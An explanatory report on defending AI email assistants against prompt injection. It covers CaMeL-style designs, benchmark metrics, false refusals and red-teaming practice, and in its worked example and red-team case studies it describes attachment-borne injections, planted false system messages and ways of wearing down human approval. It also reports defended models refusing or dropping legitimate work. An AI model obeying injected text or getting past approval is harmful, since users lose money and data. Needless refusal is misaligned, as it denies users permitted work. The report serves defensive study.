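CaMeL's designers knew a great deal about attacks. Five of its ten authors also worked on the study in which Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences. They may not have needed that experience to design CaMeL, but it can't be cited as the work of people who had never attacked anything. Teams that adopt such a design also need some attack knowledge, starting with the threat model.

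CaMeL treats everything in the user's request as trustworthy, including a stranger's email that the user has pasted in, so the team has to plan for pasted text here too. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the designs they reviewed properly specifies how to label data by source, although everything else depends on the labels. FIDES, another design based on information flow, trusts any data that a developer forgets to label.

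Policy writers also have to think about what an attacker might want. A team concerned only about leaks could reasonably let the assistant email colleagues without approval, since no information would leave the company. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such an email to ask a colleague to approve something sensitive or ignore a security alert.

Stricter policies don't solve the problem, because they also block legitimate work. Garby and colleagues attribute CaMeL's low completion rate on the banking tasks to restrictions that make many tasks impossible. To loosen a policy safely, the team has to know which blocked actions are dangerous, and that requires some understanding of both the business and its attackers.

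CaMeL's policies can't express some rules, because each policy applies to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate every open incident before it finishes. No single tool call would break that rule. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before running it and has the model repair any program that fails. This takes expertise in formal logic, and somebody still has to decide what the rules should be.

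The user's phrasing also affects how much protection a policy can give. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user's request left to outside content. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 43 percent of the time when the user specified everything, 64 percent when the user named the action but left details such as the amount to a document, and 88 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Progent and two other defences that restrict an agent's actions kept success to 11 percent or less in all three groups, partly by allowing only read-only tools for many of the vaguest requests, which also prevented the agent from carrying out those requests.

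### Flaws in the protective code

The guarantee in the formula applies to the design, but programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. Garby and colleagues found several cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost track of where data came from or who was allowed to see it. One is a problem computer scientists first described in the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two other leaks in the system.

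Finding such flaws takes knowledge of how programs leak information, for instance by behaving differently depending on a secret. This is attack knowledge, but not the same sort needed to write a persuasive injection. A specialist in programming languages who has never fooled a chatbot might find flaws that someone skilled at fooling chatbots would miss.

Such a specialist may also be able to rule out a whole class of flaws. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that any result influenced by labelled data also carries its label. The theorem allows exceptions that a program states explicitly, and doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.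 The guarantee depends on developers labelling each source correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

Combining several safe parts can also produce an unsafe system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied products in which one agent delegates work to others. They gave each agent its own CaMeL protection and found that data one agent correctly treated as untrusted could reach another as part of a trusted request. Their attack succeeded even though every agent followed its own rules.

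In the researchers' wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when they redesigned how agents communicate so that requests and outside data travel separately. The system also completed fewer tasks after the redesign, though the drop was modest with the strongest models. The flaw caused few failures in these tests, but an attacker who knew about it could have targeted it every time.

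### Adaptive tests of restricted agents

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from static tests, as Narisetty and colleagues warn, so it doesn't show that a restricted agent would resist an attacker who has studied it.

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model as the agent. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, so they aimed the attack at that model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. The adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 percent. They suspect that the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the attack less convincing to the agent. If so, the low success rate is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27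 percent.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test in which a language model rewrote each attack over six rounds. Their results suggest that attackers do better against the parts of a defence that rely on a model's judgement. DRIFT restricts an agent to a plan but also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Rewriting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT on each of three models, though the highest rate was only 9 percent. CaMeL makes its final decision from tags and fixed rules, so rewording an attack doesn't help if the rules are correct.

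This supports the case for designs that don't depend on knowing the attack, but six rounds of rewriting is a modest effort. A more determined attacker might instead look for a mistake in the policies or the code.

### Harm within the permitted actions

Even a perfect implementation allows some attacks, because the harmful action may be exactly what the user asked for. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent followed its plan exactly and paid the wrong person.

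CaMeL's designers found the same case in their tests and treated it as outside their threat model. The agent could refuse to make any payment based on a file, but then it couldn't do the user's task. When Garby and colleagues' agent had this restriction, the attack failed, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

These designs also do little to stop attacks that only affect the text an assistant produces. In the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed, hidden instructions could make the assistant's summary present a dangerous email as legitimate. The assistant would take no forbidden action, since the user had asked for a summary. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this. Meta likewise warns that an agent can follow the Rule of Two and still give its user false information.

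To protect payments, the team could have the assistant compare the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's existing record, and ask a person to phone the supplier if they differ. The check would work however the attacker worded the email, and it would also catch ordinary forged invoices. The person most likely to suggest it works in the accounts department and has seen invoice fraud before, but may know nothing about language models.

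## Measuring usefulness and abuse resistance together

An email assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful attacks, but nobody would want to use it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that a model that does less is "naturally harder to attack". A team that hardens its product therefore has to check, in the same round of tests, that the product still does its job.

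### Three measures that can move apart

*AgentDojo* (2024) defines three measures that many later agent studies use. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks that it completes correctly and without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

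Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's mailbox. If the assistant ignores the instructions and writes the summary, it has completed the task under attack. If it forwards the mailbox, the attack has succeeded. If it detects the instructions and stops, the attack fails, but the user doesn't get the summary. A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the assistant wrote the summary or just stopped.

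*CT0* (2026), which introduces a language model for cybersecurity, tested several guards on an agent using 32 tasks, with two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the clean tasks, and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One guard reduced successful attacks to 4, but also reduced completed clean tasks to 13. A better guard reduced successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 clean tasks. A filter that matched fixed patterns of text stopped all 64 attacks, but reduced the number of attacked tasks the agent completed from 42 to 18 out of 64.

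Benign utility can also stay high while utility under attack falls sharply. *Kairos* (2026) presents a system that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. On AgentDojo, the system cut attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did without the defence, whether or not it was under attack. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, benign utility fell only from 53.3 to 51.7 percent, but utility under attack fell from 55.5 to 37.1 percent. Progent, the rule-based defence, also kept its benign utility on that benchmark but completed only 5.8 percent of the attacked tasks. Anyone who can email a user of such an assistant can stop it working, and NIST lists disabling a system as one of four aims attackers may have.

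Researchers often combine the measures into one score, and the formula matters. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds utility under attack to the percentage of attacks that fail. An agent that refuses everything would get 0 + 100 = 100, almost the same as the 102.09 that an unprotected model scored on the banking tasks. *Kairos* multiplies instead:

score = benign utility × (1 − attack success rate)

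Under this formula, an agent that refuses everything scores zero. But the formula omits utility under attack, so Progent shared the top score on the second benchmark despite completing almost none of the attacked tasks. It also hides differences that matter when choosing an agent. An agent with 90 percent utility that falls for a fifth of attacks and one with 74 percent utility that falls for 3 percent both score about 72 percent, though a bank would want the safer agent and the maker of a shopping-list app would want the more useful one.

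### False refusals

A false refusal happens when a product turns down a legitimate request or blocks a clean document. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that increasingly restrictive models are hampering security teams during live incidents. These teams ask questions that sound like an attacker's, so they are among the people most likely to get a false refusal.

Even a low rate of false refusals can make an agent fail many tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) points out that a single refusal can end a multi-step task, which a per-step refusal rate doesn't show. If an agent wrongly refuses 2 percent of steps, the errors are independent, and any one of them ends the task, the agent will fail about a third of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰).

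Some false refusals come from shortcuts that a defence learns in training. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one word common in attacks to a harmless request raised refusal rates by 40 to 50 percent, in both retrained models and separate detectors. Other words did not have this effect. When researchers put two harmless tasks in one message, retrained models often refused the second more than half the time, although they handled it correctly on its own. Presumably the planted instructions in their training data usually came late in the text. A team that tests only short, single requests would miss this problem.

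A product can also fail the user without refusing. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between a model that obeys a planted instruction, one that ignores that part of the text, and one that treats it as material to work on. Someone who wants an email translated needs all of it translated, including any sentence that sounds like a command. All four defences in the study made models obey less often but also leave more out. Where models had previously obeyed, SecAlign mostly made them process the text correctly, while DefensiveTokens mostly made them omit it, raising omissions by as much as 42 percentage points. The two defences were about equally good at stopping attacks, so measuring attack success alone would not have revealed this difference.

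*RAISED* (2026) reports that training a model to resist injection can also make the agent leave a task unfinished when it needs guidance from a tool's output. For example, the agent may ignore a checkout page that tells it to log in first. A team has to include such tasks in its tests, because a benchmark in which every outside instruction is an attack rewards the agent for ignoring them all.

### When almost every alarm is false

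Because attacks are rare, even a detector that wrongly flags few clean documents can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90 percent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. In a million documents, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 percent, are real.

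In general, if p is the share of documents that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean documents that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A detector that caught every attack would barely help, because only 100 of its 10,099 alarms, about 1 percent, would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one clean document in 11,000.

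If the assistant blocks every flagged document, users lose about 111 legitimate documents for each malicious one it stops. That may be worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 111 times as much harm as losing a legitimate document, as a diverted supplier payment easily could. But many of the attacks would have failed anyway. If the model resists 95 percent of them, the detector prevents only 4 or 5 successful attacks per million documents, and users lose more than 2,000 legitimate documents for each one prevented.

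Asking the user to confirm, though it seems gentler, would teach most people to click "continue" before they saw a real warning. Someone whose assistant reads 100 documents a day would get about one warning a day, but a real one only about every four months.

The team can do much better by asking only when a flagged document leads to a risky action, such as a payment or a message to a new address. Suppose 1 percent of clean documents lead to such an action, every malicious one does, and the detector is as accurate as before. The million documents now produce about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, so nearly half the warnings are real. The improvement comes from knowing which actions matter. Another option is to let the assistant summarise a flagged document without access to its tools for sending and changing things, so that a false alarm causes the user little inconvenience.

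*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested 949 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacks. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of them. Asking for approval recovered less than half of the loss, and the simulation doesn't account for the time people spend answering or the approvals they give without reading.

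One in 10,000 is only an example, and nobody seems to know the true rate for ordinary mail. It could be one in 100 for an executive whom fraudsters target, and with no other change, almost half of the detector's alarms would then be real. Benchmarks don't reflect the true rate either. AgentDojo has 629 attacks for 97 ordinary tasks, so a team that averages over all the test cases gives attacks far more weight than they have in most inboxes.

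### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the attack tool of the same name, provides the strongest evidence that products have to give up utility for resistance. The researchers tested seven defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarising reports. No defence both preserved utility and resisted the adaptive attacker. The table gives average percentages for five defences. The other two, which only add text to the prompt, did about as well as no defence.

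| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 92 | 100 |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 92 | 100 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 82 | 92 |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 89 | 96 |
| DataFilter | 63 | 49 | 71 |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 52 | 63 |

Much of DataSentinel's apparent resistance in the averages came from the model completing fewer tasks. On the six sets of tasks with long inputs, DataSentinel cut the completion rate from 48 to 13 percent, and attacks succeeded 18 percent of the time. On the other seven, the model still completed 91 percent of tasks, and attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues explain the general pattern similarly, writing that the more aggressive defences block malicious and harmless text indiscriminately.

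But a team can sometimes improve resistance without losing utility. PromptGuard did worse than PIGuard in every column of the table, so switching from PromptGuard to PIGuard would improve both.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents. Defences that only change the text preserved utility but added almost no security. Progent had the lowest attack success rate for one type of attack but completed fewer than 30 percent of tasks. The survey also warns that a defence can look fast because it gives up early.

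Other studies report better resistance without a loss of usefulness. Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks did not affect its normal capabilities, and that they also used purpose-built tasks to test for excessive refusals. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for either, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss the tests would have detected.

PIPETTE trains agents on varied attacks and teaches them to check their actions against the user's request. According to Zorz, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of clean AgentDojo tasks (63 of 97) after this training, up from 61.86 percent (60 of 97) before. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming one tool shifted AgentDojo's benign utility by about 5 points, down on tasks that needed the tool and up on those that didn't, though the paper treats this effect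 as suggestive. The three extra tasks are therefore weak evidence of an improvement, but they make a large loss unlikely. This matters because, as Zorz notes, standard training can teach agents to quit whenever data looks suspicious.

SecAlign sometimes raises utility by more than this. In *Heads of Security* (2026), it increased the share of clean tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed from 53.7 to 67.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 33.7 to 41.7 percent on AgentDyn, but reduced it from 66.5 to 62.7 percent on a third benchmark. However, Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign with adaptive attacks. A defence that preserves utility but stops only weak attackers doesn't refute the trade-off that Yin and colleagues describe.

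These studies tested different kinds of defences against different kinds of attackers. Six of the seven defences in the *PISmith* comparison were filters or extra instructions around an unchanged model, and the seventh, PromptArmor, used another model to remove suspicious text. OpenAI and the PIPETTE researchers retrained the model itself. The *PISmith* attacker learned from 15,000 practice attempts and could succeed just by getting an advertisement or a fake error message into the answer. The attackers that tested PIPETTE had around 250 tries per task and had to make an agent take an action. OpenAI tested its model mostly with attacks by GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data. These results therefore don't contradict Yin and colleagues' finding, which may hold for filters around small models but not for well-trained large models.

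A single study can also test abuse resistance and usefulness on different kinds of tasks. *LivePI* (2026) reports that adding seven custom rules cut attack success to zero with little effect on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. The rules covered risks involving, for example, cryptocurrency wallets and firewall controls, while the ordinary tasks were mostly office work, research and coding. If few of those tasks involved the areas the rules covered, the test could hardly have shown how much the rules hinder someone who manages a firewall.

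Some trade-off between usefulness and abuse resistance seems unavoidable when honest and malicious text look the same to the product, as with an emailed claim that the head of department has approved a refund. Giving the assistant access to the approval records can remove this trade-off, but a better detector can't. Much of the trade-off in current products probably comes from missing information and crude defences, and a team can address both.

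### Scoring the request and the response separately

Jailbreaks are difficult because the same topic can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asks for. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, deals with this. Most people who ask a model about cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders, so Scale counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

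Scale's graders first score what the user asked for, using only the prompt and before reading the response, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. For example, someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while someone who gets working code only has to choose a target.

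The two scores together determine how serious a failure is, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium failure if the user meant to scan their own software, but a critical one if the request specified someone to attack. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking parts.

Scale tests for excessive caution by writing four versions of each topic and checking that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises. A model fails if it refuses all four or answers all four. A team could test its email assistant the same way with requests about scam letters, from a question about how staff can recognise them to a request for one that impersonates a particular bank.

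Scale also reports how often six models gave harmful answers to 1,849 misuse prompts. The rate was 44 percent for the worst, an open-weight model, and under 1 percent for the best two. These figures measure only abuse resistance, so a model that refused everything would have scored zero.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The weighting makes sense there because the index is limited to harms that almost everyone condemns. It would be a poor fit for an email assistant, since nearly all of its users' requests are honest.

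### Setting a release threshold

A single combined score lets a gain on one measure hide a loss on another, so a team does better to set a separate limit for each and release a version only if it meets them all. It should write the limits down before testing, when nobody yet knows which ones the new version will miss. For the email assistant, they might look like this:

| Measure | Example of a limit |
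|---|---|
| Clean tasks completed | No more than 3 points below the current version |
| Legitimate requests refused or blocked | Under 5 percent for every common kind of request |
| Attacked tasks completed | At least nine-tenths of the clean rate |
| Attacks that cause a payment or a leak | None in 300 adaptive attempts per technique |
| Attacks that only distort a summary | Under 5 percent of scenarios |

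The numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Attacks that move money have their own row because well-written summaries can't make up for them. The limit applies to each technique separately because an average can hide one that works. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting coverage beside the attack success rate for the same reason.

*CapLite* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a small company's account of its own product, shows how such a test can go wrong. The gate it describes stops an agent from sending anything to an address that the user didn't type. In the company's test, the gate blocked all 30 attacks and wrongly blocked 1 of 30 legitimate tasks, or 3.3 percent, which met the target of under 5 percent. But it also blocked all five tasks in a further trial, where the user named a person and the agent had to look up the address. If a quarter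 of real requests were like those five, the gate would block more than a quarter of legitimate work.

Thirty tasks are also too few. With one false block in 30, the true rate could be 15 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it is under 5 percent, a team needs about 59 typical tasks with no false blocks, or 93 with one. If 300 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 1 percent, but only for that attacker and technique.

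Alfred and Bob first released their gate in a mode that logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. This lets a team measure false refusals on real work, including requests that nobody thought to put in the test. The gate gives no protection during that time, so the team should keep its existing defences running.

If a version misses a limit, the team can try a better defence or reduce what the product does. An assistant that can't meet the limit on payments might still be worth releasing with payments removed. The team would then have to rerun the utility tests, taking into account the users who had relied on that feature.

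## What AI red teams do and what builders learn from them

A limit such as "no payments in 300 adaptive attempts" only works if someone makes the attempts. A red team does this, and if an attempt succeeds, the team gives engineers the details they need. The name comes from war games. In the Prussian army's tabletop game of 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy and blue for Prussia, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta explain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Security people still call the defenders the blue team.

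### One exercise on the email assistant

Suppose a company is about to release a version of its email assistant that can add tasks to a user's list, and that asks for approval if a task involves a payment. A red team has two weeks to test it.

The testers and the product team first agree on the scope, including which version to attack and what is off limits, such as real customers' mail. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that testing a model without its safeguards can reveal its basic risks early, but the results may become obsolete once the developer adds the safeguards. This product is nearly finished, so the testers get the version customers will get, with an invented mailbox and invented suppliers.

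The team then defines the threat model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Here the worst harm is a payment to the wrong account, and the likely attacker is a fraudster who can email the user but can't see what the assistant does. The team also considers the case of an honest supplier who really has changed banks, because a product can cause harm when nobody is attacking it.

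The testers then send emails, watch what the assistant does and revise their attempts. One attempt works on the fourth day. After reading an attachment, the assistant proposes a task to change a supplier's bank details, but the approval screen describes it as routine record-keeping, and the tester playing the user approves it.

One success could be a fluke, so the testers send the same email 20 more times, starting afresh each time, and the attack works 3 times. They check that the false task really is in the list, then remove parts of the email one by one to see which ones the attack needs.

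The testers need the engineers' help to trace the cause. A transcript shows what the assistant read and did, but the source code shows that the model writes the text on the approval screen just after reading the stranger's attachment. An attacker who can influence the model can therefore also influence the text that is supposed to warn the user. The testers might have guessed this, but someone who knows the code has to confirm it.

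The engineers now need mainly defensive knowledge to choose a repair. Retraining the model might make the attack succeed less often. Blocking attachments would stop the attack, but it would also stop many legitimate invoices. The engineers instead have ordinary code write the approval text from the action itself, showing the supplier's name and the old and new account numbers. For this repair, they need to know how the product is built and what a busy accounts clerk will notice, but not how the attachment changed the model's behavior.

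Retesting also requires attack knowledge. The testers send the original email 20 times, and the screen shows the true account numbers every time. If the attack still worked 15 percent of the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be only 4 percent (0.85²⁰). But the earlier 3 successes in 20 are also consistent with a true rate of 5 percent, which would make the chance of 20 failures 36 percent. The team needs about 60 runs to reduce that chance to about 5 percent. The testers also look for ways around the repair, such as spreading the change over several harmless-looking tasks. The product team checks that legitimate changes still get through.

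### What an engineer needs from the report

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Where possible, they match the methods to MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques. One of their examples is an email assistant that follows a scammer's hidden instructions and shows the user a malicious link. The first five rows of the table apply their scheme to the false payment task, and the last three add other information an engineer would need.

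| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release version with mail, task list and approval screen |
| Actor | Fraudster who can email the user but can't see the assistant's actions |
| Methods | Indirect prompt injection in an attachment, with the files and steps needed to repeat it |
| Weakness | The model writes the approval text after reading a stranger's attachment |
| Impact | The user unknowingly approves a change of bank details |
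| Success rate | 3 of 20 fresh attempts |
| Behaviour to preserve | Honest changes of bank details still reach the user |
| Owner and test | Approval-screen team; both account numbers must appear in every run |

The success rate belongs in the report because AI failures are often harder to describe precisely than ordinary software flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers may not know how often it will do so, why it works or which other prompts would work. People may also disagree about whether the content is harmful. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the exact prompt and answer, the type of problem and a risk level, often with notes on how they chose that level. An engineer who thinks the risk is lower can then see where they disagree with the tester.

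Engineers can easily forget a red team's written report once they have fixed the problem. In May 2026, Microsoft released a tool that lets them turn a finding into an automatic test that runs whenever they change the product. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that the tool supplies the attack methods, while engineers write and run the tests and treat a failure like any other bug. Builders therefore regularly use attack knowledge that other people developed.

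The tool can repeat each test and require, for example, that an action be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. That threshold would be far too loose for payments, since an assistant could pass while helping the fraudster in one run out of five.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Some of these products were standalone models, and others were assistants, plugins and other applications that used models. The team worked mainly on application security in 2021 and later increasingly tested for harmful content as well.

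The team often found that simple attacks worked at least as well as sophisticated ones. Researchers have worked hard on attacks that use a model's internals to calculate the most effective input, but these need a lot of computing power and a level of access that most commercial products don't give. One image-reading model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same request appeared as text in a picture. Newer models resist many simple attacks, so this may now be less true of models on their own.

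It probably still holds for whole products, where an attacker can combine several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the product write a program using those functions, and ran the program to extract private data. They wrote the prompts by hand, and the attack depended on understanding how the parts fitted together. An engineer needs the same understanding to repair the product, so attack knowledge and defensive knowledge overlap here.

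Some of the weaknesses had little to do with AI. A video-processing application used an outdated component that let an attacker upload a malicious file and potentially reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. This is the only one of the paper's five case studies that includes a repair. The other four concern harmful content, scams, gender bias and conversations with distressed users, and it is much less clear what would completely repair those problems.

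Google Cloud's security consultants found a similar mixture in a bank's chatbot before its release. Daniels and Muneer (2026) report in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* that the testers took control of the database server through SQL injection, an old flaw that parameterised queries prevent. The chatbot also accepted whatever conversation history the user's device sent back. The testers added false system messages to that history, the model treated them as genuine, and the testers could then make unauthorised changes to accounts.

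Daniels and Muneer recommend cryptographic signatures to detect changes to the history, and code that rejects system messages from the user's side. Any experienced web developer could make both fixes. A tester who only knew how to trick the model might have reported that the chatbot could be tricked and missed that the application accepted data it should have checked.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. Microsoft describes the red team's work as breaking the technology so that others can build it back stronger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that repairs can introduce new risks. They suggest that purple teaming, where attackers and defenders work together through repeated rounds of attack and repair, may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would.

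### What Microsoft has found since

In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a list of the ways AI agents can fail, based partly on internal tests of the company's own agents (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of testing agents already in use.

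The testers exploited human approval most consistently. They wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too small to need review. Some attacks began with an outside message and led to a serious outcome, such as stolen data, without the user doing anything after starting the agent. Microsoft gives no counts, so it's hard to say how often approval fails, but these findings are a serious warning for any product that relies on it.

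Microsoft's recommended fixes include separating combined actions before asking for approval, requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, and basing the approval text on the actual tool calls, as the engineers did for the email assistant. Each fix addresses a specific way of getting past approval. Many designers evidently hadn't thought of these fixes, though they could have done so without a red team.

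Many of the most damaging attacks also relied on details of the product's design, such as its tools or its rules for requesting approval. Testers could often get these details just by asking the agent. This is a practical argument for Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is known, because the product itself may reveal its design.

Red teams usually find design mistakes late, when the product is mostly built. Microsoft says its most expensive safety failures nearly always began with design decisions that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an agent a particular tool. Ordinary software security has gradually moved from testing finished programs to analysing code and design, and then to standards for how companies develop software, according to Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026).

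### What people, software and outsiders find

Google uses its own staff, software and outsiders to find attacks on Workspace. Gavish explains that staff then use AI to generate variants of each attack and set some aside, so that they can also test a defence on examples it wasn't trained on. For an urgent attack, they can change a setting or block a known pattern of text much faster than they can retrain a model. This gives them time to retrain the model, which they still need to do because an attacker may get round the block with new wording.

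People are especially good at noticing problems nobody has thought to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues use software to generate prompts, run attacks and score answers, but they rely on people to decide which risks matter and to recognise new kinds of harm. They bring in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons because a language model can't reliably judge how dangerous an answer is. They also need people who understand other languages and cultures, and who can tell how a distressed user might take a chatbot's reply.

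Software can try far more attack variations than people can, and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it works. It is also the practical way to recheck old findings after every update. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red can discover new attacks, but someone still has to define what counts as harm.

Outside testers don't share the developers' assumptions. OpenAI has used outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for this: to discover new risks, test safeguards, add specialist knowledge and make the assessment more independent. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice. This was a fault as well as a fraud risk, and OpenAI developed safeguards and automatic tests for it. Other testers got past DALL-E's ban on sexual images by describing innocent things that look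 similar, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

Insiders know more about the product, but this can limit their imagination. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws related to that training and become less creative. Of 15 red teamers interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, calling them inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so this complaint may be out of date.

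None of these sources compares the three groups on the same product with equal time and money, so a company can't use the sources to decide how much to spend on each group. But using only one group would be risky, since each can find things the others are likely to miss.

### Penetration tests, benchmarks and capability evaluations

In ordinary cybersecurity, a penetration test is a search for weaknesses within an agreed scope, usually with the defenders' knowledge and cooperation. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a blog post by someone who has built AI testing tools, explains that a red-team exercise is a broader simulation of a real attack. The exercise can include breaking into a building or deceiving staff, and the defenders often don't know it is happening, so it also tests whether they notice and respond.

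By that definition, the two-week exercise on the email assistant was a penetration test. Much of what companies call AI red teaming is also penetration testing, or something narrower that covers only the model. What the testers tried matters more than the label. A company that wants to know whether its security staff would notice stolen mail has to test those staff as well as the assistant.

A benchmark compares models on the same set of tasks. Red teamers adapt to one product and can look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave benchmarking to other teams at Microsoft, but a red team's findings can become part of a new benchmark. OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3 when it based a larger automated test on testers' prompts.

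A capability evaluation measures what a model can do or, in some cases, how much it helps people do something harmful. A red team might show that the email assistant will write a convincing scam letter. To find out how much this helps scammers, researchers would have to compare people using the assistant with people using only ordinary tools like web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include such a comparison, and that exercises usually end once the harmful content appears. The scam-letter finding is still enough for a product team to justify a repair, but it doesn't show how much safer the repair would make people.

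### Red teaming as security theater

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming is that it can become "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three shared specific examples of what testers found. The developers proposed or made repairs, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the repairs worked.

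Releasing a model after finding problems can be reasonable, since the exercise is meant to find problems the developer can repair. The missing details are a stronger objection. Feffer and colleagues also found that testers with little time tended to stay with topics where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder topics could go untested. But in every case, red teaming seemed to reveal harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed, and they objected to treating it as an answer to every risk, not to the practice itself.

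Ren and colleagues found cases that look much more like exercises done for show. One tester said his boss had hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team found that it could interrupt a weather-forecasting system. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and leaders ordered the testers to stop. These accounts show how a company can run a red-team exercise and learn very little from it. They come from a few anonymous people, many with less than a year's experience, so they don't establish how common such pressure is.

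Red teamers have accepted much of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues cite it when they write that red teaming is "not a panacea", and they say outsiders should help set the limits for acceptable risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and offer their scheme as a step towards common reporting, though they list standards as an open question. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a company has to track each finding, decide how urgent it is, repair it and check that the repair causes no new problems, or red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Tools that turn findings into permanent tests help with the last step, but only if the company runs the tests and acts on the failures.

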